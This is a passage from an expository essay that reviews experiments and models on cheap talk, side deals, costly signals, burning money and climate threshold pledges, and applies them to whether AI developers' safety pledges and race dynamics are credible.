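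The computer formed the groups of three from fixed sets of six people, so members of a set could influence one another over the eight rounds. Grandjean and colleagues counted each set as a single observation, which left only eight or nine per condition. Even so, the share of groups choosing all-X was clearly higher with public messages alone than in any other condition, and the other three conditions didn't differ significantly from each other.

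In the last exchange before choosing, 84 per cent of public messages from people with both public and private channels promised X, compared with 86 per cent from people with only the public channel. Yet people with both channels chose X far less often. Common knowledge would have let the players in the electronic mail game coordinate, but it helped little here because it couldn't rule out a side deal.

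The experiment was published in two versions, and the figures given here are from the earlier one, from 2014. *Communication structure and coalition-proofness* (Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues, 2017) presents the predictions in terms of coalition-proofness and reaches the same conclusions. The data archive UniData (2016) lists the same 210 participants and four conditions for the 2017 version.

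### Promising X to one partner and Y to the other

When players could send both public and private messages, the most common strategy was to promise X publicly, repeat the promise privately to one partner, and tell the other partner Y. Across all rounds, 54 per cent of players did this in their last exchange. When they could send only private messages, 47 per cent told one partner X and the other Y, which meant lying to one of them.

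Players quickly became more likely to send their two partners different messages. In the first round with private messages alone, 65 per cent promised X to both partners and 26 per cent sent one message of each kind. By the seventh round, 28 per cent promised X to both and 63 per cent sent one of each.

The trick often worked. With private messages alone, about a third of groups contained exactly two players who had exchanged at least one message of Y between them. In the first five rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of these groups ended with two players sharing the gains and the third getting nothing. The figure later fell to about 40 per cent. It was generally higher with both public and private messages, reaching more than 80 per cent in the fifth round.

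In the early rounds, people with a private channel who had seen only promises of X chose X about 80 per cent of the time, much as people did when all messages were public, although in theory they should have ignored all the messages. In the final rounds, more than a third still chose it. Grandjean and colleagues also asked everyone how likely each partner was to choose X. By the end, if two people had promised each other X, each gave the other about a 50 per cent chance of keeping the promise. If a player's two partners decide independently, X is worthwhile only when each partner has more than about an 80 per cent chance of choosing it, so most of the people who still chose X were either unusually trusting or not following their own estimates.

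With private messages alone, 12 per cent of people told both partners that they planned to choose Y, although someone who intends to choose Y does better if one partner doesn't know. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have disliked breaking promises, but think this motive was minor.

### How far the result reaches

The game's payoffs suit public promises unusually well. A player who chooses Y alone gets nothing, so a player can profit from breaking an agreement only with a partner. But a firm that breaks a joint promise to delay its AI system may well profit alone. Its rivals would then have Aumann's reason to doubt its public promise, even if the firms had no private channel.

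In other ways, the experiment may have made betrayal easier than it is between firms. The players were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so Cleo couldn't warn anyone about Ada after the round or refuse to deal with her again. The messages were also fixed, so Ben couldn't tell Cleo that Ada had offered him a deal, whereas a firm that receives such an offer can expose it. However, firms that deal with each other for years can learn to trust each other with a secret. The stakes were a few euros, and larger gains might make betrayal more tempting or make people more careful about whom they trust.

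Free conversation doesn't necessarily prevent side deals. Grandjean and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Marco Castillo and Gregory Leo in which people could chat freely in public and in private, and some used the chat to organise betrayals. In a game where two players had a common interest opposed to that of the third, Moreno and Wooders (1998) found that talking beforehand led people to coordinate in ways that Nash equilibrium couldn't explain.

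Companies usually can't show they have no private channel, so their rivals may suspect a side deal behind any public promise. Antitrust law may help because it makes a secret deal between two firms riskier, which should make their public promises easier to believe.

### One speaker and two audiences

A public statement can also reach people with different interests. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, examined how this affects a speaker's honesty. One of their examples is a firm that knows how profitable it is and deals with both a bond-rating agency and a trade union. It always wants a high rating and low wage demands. Whatever its actual profits, it would claim high profits if it spoke only to the agency and low profits if it spoke only to the union, so neither should believe what it says in private.

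In public, the firm cannot tell the two audiences different things. Suppose a high rating is worth 3 to the firm when its profits are high and 2 when they are low, while low wage demands are worth 2 when profits are high and 3 when they are low. If both audiences believe the firm, claiming high profits gets the high rating and claiming low profits gets the low wage demands. Telling the truth is then worth 3 and lying is worth 2, whether profits are high or low. The firm therefore tells the truth in public, although it would lie to either audience in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect mutual discipline.

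More generally, let v be the speaker's gain from telling one listener the truth instead of a lie, and let w be the speaker's gain from doing the same with the other listener. Either may be negative. In private, the first listener can believe the speaker only if v is at least zero in both states of the world, and the second only if w is. In public, the listeners can believe the speaker only if v + w is at least zero in both states. A speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will therefore also be honest with both in public.

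If the speaker has a reason to be honest with only one of the listeners, the result depends on which relationship matters more. The honest relationship may keep the speaker truthful in public, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. Alternatively, the temptation to mislead the other listener may make public talk unreliable for both, which they call subversion. They suggest that summit meetings between heads of state might produce nothing but posturing if every word were public.

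This guarantee applies only to a speaker who would tell each listener the whole truth. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three kinds of speaker and identifies cases in which private messages convey some information but no public statement is credible.

Speakers may also say nothing even when people would believe them. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a boss has decided which of two employees to promote and wants both to stay. If each would stay for an even chance of promotion, the boss does better to keep quiet, because if the boss honestly announced the choice, the other employee would leave.

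Like these speakers, a firm making a pledge has several audiences, though it announces a plan rather than reporting a fact. A firm might promise to delay its AI system so that rivals wait too, while secretly planning to release early. If investors and customers hear the promise and take their money elsewhere, bluffing becomes less attractive, so rivals have more reason to believe the firm. But if the promise mainly wins favour with the public and regulators, the firm has a further reason to make it whether or not it intends to wait.

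Experiments support the basic theory, at least for speakers. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) had 48 Princeton students play games in which one person knew the result of a random draw and reported it to one or two others. A speaker whose message conveys nothing would tell the truth about half the time.

| Case | Truthful to each listener alone | Truthful to both in public |
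|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% |

The games with one listener always came first, so practice may explain part of the change. But practice can't easily explain why truthfulness rose in some cases and fell in others, as the theory predicts.

Listeners were worse at seeing how a second audience changed the speaker's motives. In the game of one-sided discipline, the listener whose interests conflicted with the speaker's acted on the public message only 17 per cent of the time, although it was true 92 per cent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners considered only their own conflict with the speaker. In the games with two listeners, players made such mistakes less often as they gained experience. A firm's rivals might similarly dismiss its pledge because they compete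 with the firm, even if its other audiences give it good reason to be honest.

### Public and private recommendations

The speakers in these experiments had no special way to make others believe them, but *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) studied a sender who commits to a known rule for giving advice. Two participants acted as firms deciding whether to invest. Good and bad conditions were equally likely. Investing paid off only in good conditions and, without advice, lost money on average. The sender knew the conditions and wanted both firms to invest regardless.

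The sender's best rule is to recommend investing whenever conditions are good, and sometimes when they are bad. The firms can't tell when the advice to invest is bad, but they may still gain by always following it. Under a public rule, both firms always get the same recommendation, while under the private rules in the experiment, only one firm gets the bad advice and neither sees the other's recommendation.

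In one version of the game, each firm earned more from investing if the other invested too. Public advice should persuade better in this version, because a firm that follows it can expect the other to do the same. In bad cases, a sender could publicly recommend investing 48 per cent of the time and still leave the firms slightly better off for following the advice. With private advice, the sender could give each firm that recommendation only 34 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, where computers played the sender, public advice had an even larger advantage than the theory predicted.

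In another version, each firm earned less from investing if the other invested too. Private advice should have worked better than public advice here, but the two worked equally well, for which Ziegler gives two reasons. Private advice is harder to reason about, because each firm has to guess what the other has heard, and this made people's choices more erratic. People also seemed to resent being singled out, since they invested less after bad private advice but not after bad advice that both firms had received.

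When participants took over as senders, they chose public advice in 55 per cent of rounds, and more often when the firms gained from investing together. They also used it for their own benefit, typically choosing the rule that recommended investing in bad conditions about as often as possible while still leaving the firms a small average gain from obeying.

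## Burning money and other costly signals

Aumann's hare hunter falsely promises to hunt stag because she loses nothing by making the promise. Suppose she first had to throw away something of value in front of her partner. A hare hunter in his game gets at least 7 whatever her partner does, and at most 8 if he believes her, so she would never give up more than one point to fool him. A hunter who means to hunt stag gets 9 if her partner joins her, so she could give up a point and a half and still do better than the 7 she would get if both hunted hare. Her partner can work this out, so the sacrifice should convince him even if the promise didn't.

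### What a sender is and what a sender will do

The example of education as a costly signal comes from the economist Michael Spence. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) gives a simple version. A good worker is worth 2 to an employer and a bad one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the bad worker 1 and the good worker 1/2, and teaches them nothing useful. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with slightly more than one unit and 1 to everyone else. The bad worker would have to spend more than 1 to gain 1, so he doesn't get the education. The good worker does, because he gains 1 by spending a little over 1/2.

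Education works as a signal here because it costs the two workers different amounts, and it shows what kind of worker each already is. The hunter has to show what she will do, which is still up to her. If she throws away a point and a half, she loses the same amount whether she plans to hunt stag or hare. Doing so can still reveal her plan, because only hunting stag could make up the loss.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced this kind of reasoning in 1986 and called it forward induction. A listener who sees a costly act works out what plan would make it sensible and expects the sender to carry out that plan.

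One act can signal both what someone is like and what she intends to do. In another version of Spence's example, the worker and the employer each name a wage, and the employer hires the worker only if the offer is at least as high as the demand. Ben-Porath and Dekel show that forward induction leaves a single outcome. The good worker's education shows that she is good and that she will demand nearly everything she is worth, so the employer offers it.

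### How the option to burn money decides a game

Suppose the traveller would now rather meet at St Pancras and her friend at Marylebone. If they meet at St Pancras, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If they meet at Marylebone, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they miss each other, both get nothing. Before they choose, she may burn 1 unit of her money while he watches. The table gives her payoffs.

| The traveller's plan | Friend goes to St Pancras | Friend goes to Marylebone |
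|---|---|---|
| **Keep the money, go to St Pancras** | 3 | 0 |
| **Keep the money, go to Marylebone** | 0 | 1 |
| **Burn the money, go to St Pancras** | 2 | −1 |
| **Burn the money, go to Marylebone** | −1 | 0 |

If she burns the money and goes to Marylebone, she gets 0 at best. If she instead keeps the money and picks St Pancras one time in four and Marylebone otherwise, she can expect 3/4 wherever her friend goes. A rational traveller will therefore never burn the money and go to Marylebone.

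Her friend knows this. If he sees her burn the money, he expects her at St Pancras and goes there, because 1 is better than nothing.

She can foresee his reply, so she can be sure of getting 2 by burning the money and going to St Pancras. Keeping the money and going to Marylebone would earn her at most 1, so she rules that out too.

Her friend can follow this reasoning too. If he sees her keep the money, he knows her only remaining plan is to go to St Pancras, so he goes there.

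She can therefore keep the money, go to St Pancras and get 3, which is better than the 2 she would get by burning it. She gets her favourite outcome just because she could have burned the money. If her friend had been the one who could burn money, both would have gone to Marylebone by the same reasoning. Eric van Damme published a similar example in 1989, and Ben-Porath and Dekel arrived at theirs independently.

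They proved that the result holds in any finite two-player game where the player who can burn money has a single best outcome, and the other player's action in that outcome is his only best reply to hers. She must also be able to burn any multiple of a small enough sum. They show why with a hi-lo game that pays both players 90 if they both choose High and 72 if they both choose Low. By mixing her choices, a player can guarantee herself 40, so she has no reason to burn 32 or more and then choose Low. But if 32 is the only sum she can burn, burning it and choosing High leaves her with at most 58. She might get 72 by choosing Low without burning anything, so the reasoning can't rule out that choice.

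If she can burn 10, 20, 30 or 40, the reasoning continues.

| Sum burned | Most she could get from Low | What she can already be sure of | What High pays once her partner expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
| 20 | 52 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| 0 | 72 | 80 | 90 |

In every row, choosing Low would earn her less than she can already be sure of getting, so her partner concludes that she will choose High. This raises the amount she can be sure of in the next row. By the last row, he concludes that she will choose High even if she burns nothing.

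In the hi-lo game and the stag hunt, one outcome is best for both players, so it doesn't matter which of them can burn money. With more than two players, Ben-Porath and Dekel could extend the result only by assuming that the players take turns deciding whether to burn money, that each sees only what earlier players did, and that all then choose their moves in the game at the same time. Burning money doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who has burned money still gains by defecting, so her partner learns nothing about what she will do.

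### Doubts about the reasoning

To get her 3, the traveller needs her friend to draw the right conclusion when she does nothing. He must believe that she thought about burning the money, knew how he would have reacted, and kept it because she expected something better. But he may think she just wanted to keep her money. If she does burn it, he only has to believe that she wouldn't waste it. Forward induction is therefore more plausible when people actually make a sacrifice than when they only had the option.

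The steps also rely on eliminating weakly dominated plans, which are never better than some other plan and sometimes worse. Unless she might burn the money, her friend's plan to ignore a burning is no worse than his plan to respond to it, yet the reasoning leads to the conclusion that she never will burn it. If he then saw her do it, he would have reason to doubt that she was following the theory, and he might put it down to confusion. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which he goes to Marylebone whatever she does with her money, and she keeps it and meets him there. It resembles the babbling equilibrium, in which listeners ignore what speakers say. Rubinstein observed that people don't see burned money as relevant to the game that follows.

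Ben-Porath and Dekel worried most that both players can usually burn money. In their stag hunt, each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 6 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 7 and the stag hunter gets nothing. If only one player can burn 1.5, forward induction leads both to hunt stag. If both can burn it at the same time, forward induction rules out very little. Each may believe that they will both hunt stag only if she burns the money and the other doesn't. Both then burn it and hunt hare, and each ends up with 4.5, when they could have had 6 by hunting hare without burning anything.

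When players have conflicting interests and burn money in turn, the last to burn has the advantage. Suppose that meeting at St Pancras, the traveller's favourite station, is worth 5 to her and meeting at Marylebone is worth 1, with the reverse for her friend. She can also stay at home and take a sure 2. If she turns this down, she must be hoping for 5, so her friend should go to St Pancras. But if he can burn 2 after she sets out, he can signal in the same way that he is going to Marylebone, and she would do better to stay at home. An employer can't counter the signal of Spence's worker like this, because burning money won't change her ability. Rival AI firms can respond to one another's sacrifices with their own, which makes their plans harder to signal than their abilities.

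### An auction for a seat in the game

People in experiments can pay for something without literally destroying money. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), in *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism*, auctioned the right to play a coordination game. Kim (1994), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Tacit Communication*, describes the design. In each round, 18 people bid for nine seats. The nine winners each chose an effort from 1 to 7. If M was the median effort, meaning the middle one of the nine, a player who chose e earned

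0.60 + 0.10M − 0.05(M − e)² dollars,

minus the price of the seat. Everybody earned $1.30 before paying for the seat if all chose 7, $1.20 if all chose 6, and $0.70 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when the median was 4 earned only $0.55, when choosing 4 would have earned $1.00.

The auction started at 65 cents, with all 18 people holding up bid cards. The price rose every five seconds, and people lowered their cards when it became too high for them. When only nine cards were left, their holders paid the price and played.

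Without the auction, groups never began at the best equilibrium, and they mostly stayed close to where they began. According to *Auctioning the right to play ultimatum games*, the median was nearly always 4 or 5. With the auction, the first prices were between $0.95 and $1.24, and the first median was below 7 in all but one case. Prices and medians then rose from round to round until the median reached 7 and the price was just under $1.30.

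Forward induction explains this well. Someone who pays $1.24 for a seat will lose money even if everyone chooses 6, so paying that much makes sense only in the hope that everyone will choose 7. All the winners know the price, and each can infer that the other eight have the same hope. Unlike the traveller, they didn't have to infer anything from an action that nobody took.

But an auction also selects the most optimistic people, who might have chosen high numbers anyway. Charness notes that Jack Ochs raised this problem in 1995. An experiment by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer (1996) helps separate the two explanations. They used the same kind of game but changed the payoffs in later rounds, so that players could make a profit only if the group reached a high median. Charness reports that groups moved towards better equilibria when the change was common knowledge, but that the median stayed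 where it was when players knew only about their own payoffs.

This supports the idea that a publicly known cost can coordinate a group without selecting optimists. It also weakens the case for forward induction, because players cannot infer each other's intentions from a charge that the experimenters impose. Cachon and Camerer proposed a simpler principle, loss avoidance, in which people avoid choices that are certain to lose them money and expect others to do the same. This could partly explain the auction results.

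### Sure payments and burned money

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993), one player could take a sure 300 points or play a game like the traveller's, where the players prefer different meeting places. According to forward induction, a player who turns down the points should be aiming for her favourite outcome, and play after that choice agreed with the theory. But Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for it overall. Offering the option to just one player makes her stand out, so her favourite outcome may become a focal point even if nobody considers why she turned down the points.

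In 1992, the same team had offered one player in a stag hunt a sure payment. When that player turned it down, most pairs reached the efficient outcome. That outcome was the best one for both players, so a focal point might explain this result too.

Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, used a game in which forward induction conflicts with an equilibrium that is both focal and risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which selects that equilibrium, fitted people's choices much better than forward induction did.

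In *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, Huck and Müller (2005) let one player burn money before a game like the traveller's. Players did so only about 6 per cent of the time, and the player with the option tended to get her favourite outcome, as the theory predicts. But the first player gained a similar advantage in a control condition, where she only chose between two identical games and her choice couldn't signal anything. Moving first was apparently enough to make her preference stand out. The advantage disappeared when Huck and Müller presented the whole game as a single table of plans.

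These experiments give little evidence that people draw conclusions from sacrifices that others could have made but didn't. There is better evidence that they draw conclusions from sacrifices others do make, at least when everyone can see the price and when the outcome that would justify paying it is good for the whole group. A firm that wants its rivals to believe it will wait should therefore not count on them inferring anything from what it could have given up but didn't.

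### Costly signals between states

Governments often want to show their intentions to other governments that don't trust them. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between signals that tie the sender's hands and signals that sink costs. Kai Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs in 2021. The four kinds differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects that cost.

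| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later behaviour on the cost | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises never to let AI launch nuclear weapons |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | A government builds a centre for testing AI systems |
| Instalment costs | Over several years | None | A government signs a ten-year contract for inspections of its data centres |
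| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender recovers some of the cost if it follows its plan | An army pays for AI systems whose reasoning its operators can check, which makes later safety tests cheaper |

The president loses nothing by making the promise if she keeps it, so even a leader who doubts that she will keep such a promise may be tempted to make it. Whether the promise is believable depends on how much she would lose at home and abroad by breaking it. In Aumann's stag hunt, a penalty of more than one point for breaking a promise would make promises believable, just as a strong enough dislike of lying would. Tied hands can even help in the prisoner's dilemma. In the joint project from the first section, each partner gains one point by slacking. If both have promised to work hard and would lose more than one point by breaking that promise, both do better to keep it.

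A sunk cost can't change the sender's later incentives in this way, because the money is gone whatever the sender does next. The testing centre shows that the government cared enough about safety to pay for it, or that it expected to use it. A later government could leave the centre empty, and the cost of building it would be the same. The inspection contract shows that the government expects inspections to be worth paying for over ten years, which it probably wouldn't if it planned to abandon them in two. The army's spending reveals more about its plans, because the army recovers some of the money only if it does the safety tests.

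The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, recommends costly signals as a way to avoid misunderstandings over AI. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes them as pledges or actions that expose policymakers to political, reputational or monetary losses if they back down. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which a government has already incurred whether or not it backs down. It also blurs the line between a costly signal and a pledge that nobody enforces, since a leader who breaks such a pledge may still damage her reputation. How much a pledge reveals then depends on whether people would notice a breach and how much they would care.

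CSET studied signals about military AI, the American government's statements on democratic AI, and the way companies released powerful language models. It found that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. A government and its companies can send a stronger signal by acting together. But making a signal clearer may mean disclosing more, which can conflict with privacy and security. For instance, a government that lets foreign experts inspect a military system to prove it is safe may also show them how to defeat it.

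Outsiders also have to recognise the sacrifice. A company that delays a product to test it may lose sales, but its rivals will learn little about its commitment to safety if they think the product wasn't ready anyway.

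## Pledges in a climate threshold game and a model of an AI race

Players can make a pledge believable without burning money if breaking it would cost them more than it saved. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared a game that met this condition with a version in which one rule was changed so that it didn't. Groups of ten students made almost the same pledges in both versions, but they kept nearly all of them in the first and broke most of them in the second.

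### A disaster with a known threshold

The 400 participants, students in Magdeburg, played once for money after five practice rounds with different groups. Their instructions didn't mention the climate. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and represented cheap ways to cut emissions. The other ten cost €1 each and represented an expensive technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution of their own. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges, and knew that none was binding.

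An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. The table gives a player's total payoff in the simplest cases, including €20 that the player could not spend on chips.

| The player contributes | Nine others contribute 15 chips each | Nine others contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **15 chips** | €32.50 | €10.75 |
| **Nothing** | €22.75 | €16.00 |

This game is a stag hunt. If the nine other players will either all contribute their share or all contribute nothing, a player should contribute when the chance that they all contribute is more than 35 per cent. If the nine decide independently, the player should contribute when each of them is more than about 89 per cent likely to do so.

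Aumann's objection applies here too. Someone who planned to contribute nothing would still want the others to believe her pledge, since she would get €22.75 instead of €16. But she would do much better to keep it. As Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the threshold is known. A player who deserts this group gives up €9.75 out of €32.50, while a hunter who deserts a loyal partner in Aumann's game gives up only one point out of nine.

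### What happens when nobody knows the threshold

In other versions of the game, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. A computerised wheel picked the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

When the threshold is uncertain, each chip a group contributes beyond the first 100 makes the loss one percentage point less likely. That is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs its owner €1 and returns only €0.20 to her, although it is worth €2 to the group. All ten players would do best if everyone contributed everything they could, but each gains by keeping her expensive chips, so the uncertainty makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

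| What was uncertain | Average pledge, in chips | Average group contribution | Players who gave less than they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 150.9 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 155.5 | 2% | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 15.8 | 77.2 | 82% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 79.9 | 75% | 0 of 10 |

Players pledged slightly more when the threshold was unknown than when it was known, but contributed about half as much. Sixteen of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of suffering it. Two groups with a known threshold failed to reach it, each because one member gave far less than promised.

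In the climate threshold game, uncertainty about how much action would prevent the loss undermined pledges, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not. AI companies could similarly agree that an accident would be terrible without knowing how much testing would prevent it.

Every group could make pledges, so the experiment can't show how much pledging helped. A study by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), provides better evidence. Groups of three rich and three poor players faced a known threshold. Non-binding pledges greatly improved their chances of success because the rich players could signal that they would make up for what the poor players couldn't afford.

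Pledges can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line between small uncertainty, where groups should succeed, and large uncertainty, where they should fail. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of w chips, an expensive chip is worth its price to the player who gives it when

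15/w + 0.05 > 1,

which means a range narrower than about 16 chips. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, four groups in ten avoided the loss when the range was 145 to 155, and none did when it was 140 to 160 or wider.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help groups that began with a very uncertain threshold. The threshold in their ten-round game could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Seven of the ten groups that learned halfway through that it was between $108 and $132 contributed at least $120, the expected threshold, compared with three of the ten groups that received no new information. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance.

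### Reviewing each other's pledges

The Paris climate agreement relies on countries' own pledges, with a process for reviewing them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this approach with 195 students in groups of five. The threshold was unknown, and an expensive chip cost €1 but returned at most €0.45 to the player who gave it, so the game was again a prisoner's dilemma. In three of the four conditions, players graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools. They did so after the pledges, halfway through the contributions, or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's pay.

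Reviews raised pledges more clearly than they raised contributions. Results were best when players knew that grading would take place at the end. Groups then contributed 19 per cent more than without a review, and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. The other two kinds of review had no clear effect on contributions.

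Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes almost nothing, so a generous pledge was weak evidence of what someone would do. At the final review, players gave worse grades to people who had pledged more than they gave. One or two people who gave almost nothing early on usually ruined a group's chances of reaching the threshold, partly because others then cut their contributions.

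Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that countries should combine reviews with measures that change incentives. In their 2012 paper, they gave the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't take part. If a country would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects others to.

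### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used a simple model to ask when AI developers would take precautions without being forced to. Two developers race through W rounds of work. In each round they share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie.

A safe developer pays a cost c each round and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and works at a higher speed s, but risks a disaster, with probability p, that wipes out all its earnings. Others may also discover its unsafe work, in which case it loses that round's income. This loss matters little when the race is short and the prize is large.

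In the paper's main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5, B is 10,000 and W is 100. Two safe developers split the prize, so each gets 50 per round from it, plus 2 from the market, minus 1 for safety, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds and gets 152.4 per round if it avoids disaster, while the safe developer gets 0.6. Two unsafe developers get 77 each per round if they avoid disaster. The table multiplies the unsafe payoffs by the chance of avoiding disaster but leaves out the chance of discovery.

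| Risk of disaster | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Which approach spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 51 | 61.0 | 30.8 | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 51 | 45.7 | 23.1 | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Safe |

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers without assuming that they reason about one another. The developers tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else at random. Over time, such a population usually settles on the risk-dominant option, so safety spreads only if R + S is greater than T + P.

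When p is below 1 − 1/s, developers earn more on average if all are unsafe, and unsafe development spreads. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), they earn more if all are safe, and safety spreads. Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone, where all would do better if all were safe but unsafe development spreads anyway. When s is 1.5, this zone covers risks from 33 to 78 per cent.

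The dilemma zone contains two games. Below a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent here, T is greater than R and the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it they are in a stag hunt, but safe behaviour still doesn't spread because it is too risky, since a safe developer with an unsafe rival gets almost nothing.

Even a small speed advantage creates a wide dilemma zone, because the faster developer takes the whole prize. If unsafe work is 10 per cent faster, the zone covers risks from 9 to 70 per cent. Adding developers widens it further, because at least one is then more likely to work unsafely and win.

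Han and colleagues also included developers who start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Such reciprocity often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't help in a short race. By the time one of these developers copies a rival that cut corners, the rival is ahead and will win the prize.

When the prize is very distant, income from each round matters more, and safety usually spreads. Developers can then take more precautions than would maximise their average earnings, which reverses the dilemma. But these earnings leave out harm to anyone outside the race, so a government that counted such harm would want safe development at lower levels of risk than the model's boundaries suggest.

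### Commitments that others can punish

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a stage before the race in which the two developers can agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Some developers accept and keep their word, some accept and cheat, and others refuse. Those who accept in good faith work unsafely if their rival refuses, so the rival can't take advantage of them by refusing.

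An honest developer may also punish a cheat by slowing it down, though this slows the punisher too. In one example, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which puts the punisher ahead. With punishment this effective, the model's outcome is the best one for the developers in every region. At low risk, most work unsafely and refuse to commit. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most commit, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risk, most work safely without any agreement.

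If punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might work better. An outside institution that slows cheats produces similar results. Han and colleagues prefer punishing only cheats to punishing all unsafe work, which would also stop developers from taking risks when the danger is low.

The commitments need some punishment because a false pledge can bring a higher payoff than an honest one. At a risk of 60 per cent, a developer who makes a false pledge to an honest rival gets 61.0, compared with 51 for keeping the pledge, and the rival gets 0.6. Honest developers can protect themselves from rivals who refuse to pledge, but not from those who pledge and lie. If nobody can punish the liars, false pledges spread as developers copy the most successful among them.

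Developers in the model can therefore choose whether to commit, but are penalised if they break a commitment. The 2022 journal version describes this as closer to regulation enforced by law than to traditional "soft law". The model supports voluntary agreements with penalties, but gives no reason to expect the same results from an unenforced pledge.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma where Charness's students kept about one promise in ten, the payoffs were R = 90, T = 120, P = 70 and S = 10. A penalty for breaking a pledge would change these payoffs. Suppose both players have pledged to cooperate, and anyone who breaks the pledge faces an expected penalty F (its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it). A defector then gets 120 − F against a cooperator and 70 − F against another defector.

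| Expected penalty | T | P | Resulting game | How sure a player must be that the other will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 70 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 40 | 80 | 30 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 50 | 70 | 20 | Stag hunt | 33% |
| 70 | 50 | 0 | Cooperation is always better | 0% |

When the expected penalty F is between 30 and 60, the game is a stag hunt, and a player does better by cooperating if the probability that the other player cooperates is above (60 − F)/30. This threshold falls below one half when F exceeds 45, which makes cooperation risk-dominant. When F is above 60, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

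A smaller penalty may also leave players with a reason to lie. If neither player pledges, both defect and get 70. A player who makes a false pledge and persuades the other to cooperate gets 120 − F, so a player can gain by lying if the expected penalty is below 50.

These figures depend on how often people notice a breach. If they notice only one breach in four, the actual penalty must exceed 120 for the expected penalty to exceed 30. A pledge that outsiders can't check may therefore need a penalty far larger than the gain from breaking it.

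### Promising to cooperate if others do

Even with a penalty of 40, a player who keeps a pledge while the other breaks it gets only 10. A conditional commitment can remove this danger. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 proposal by Kalai and colleagues in which each player's commitment depends on the commitments of others.

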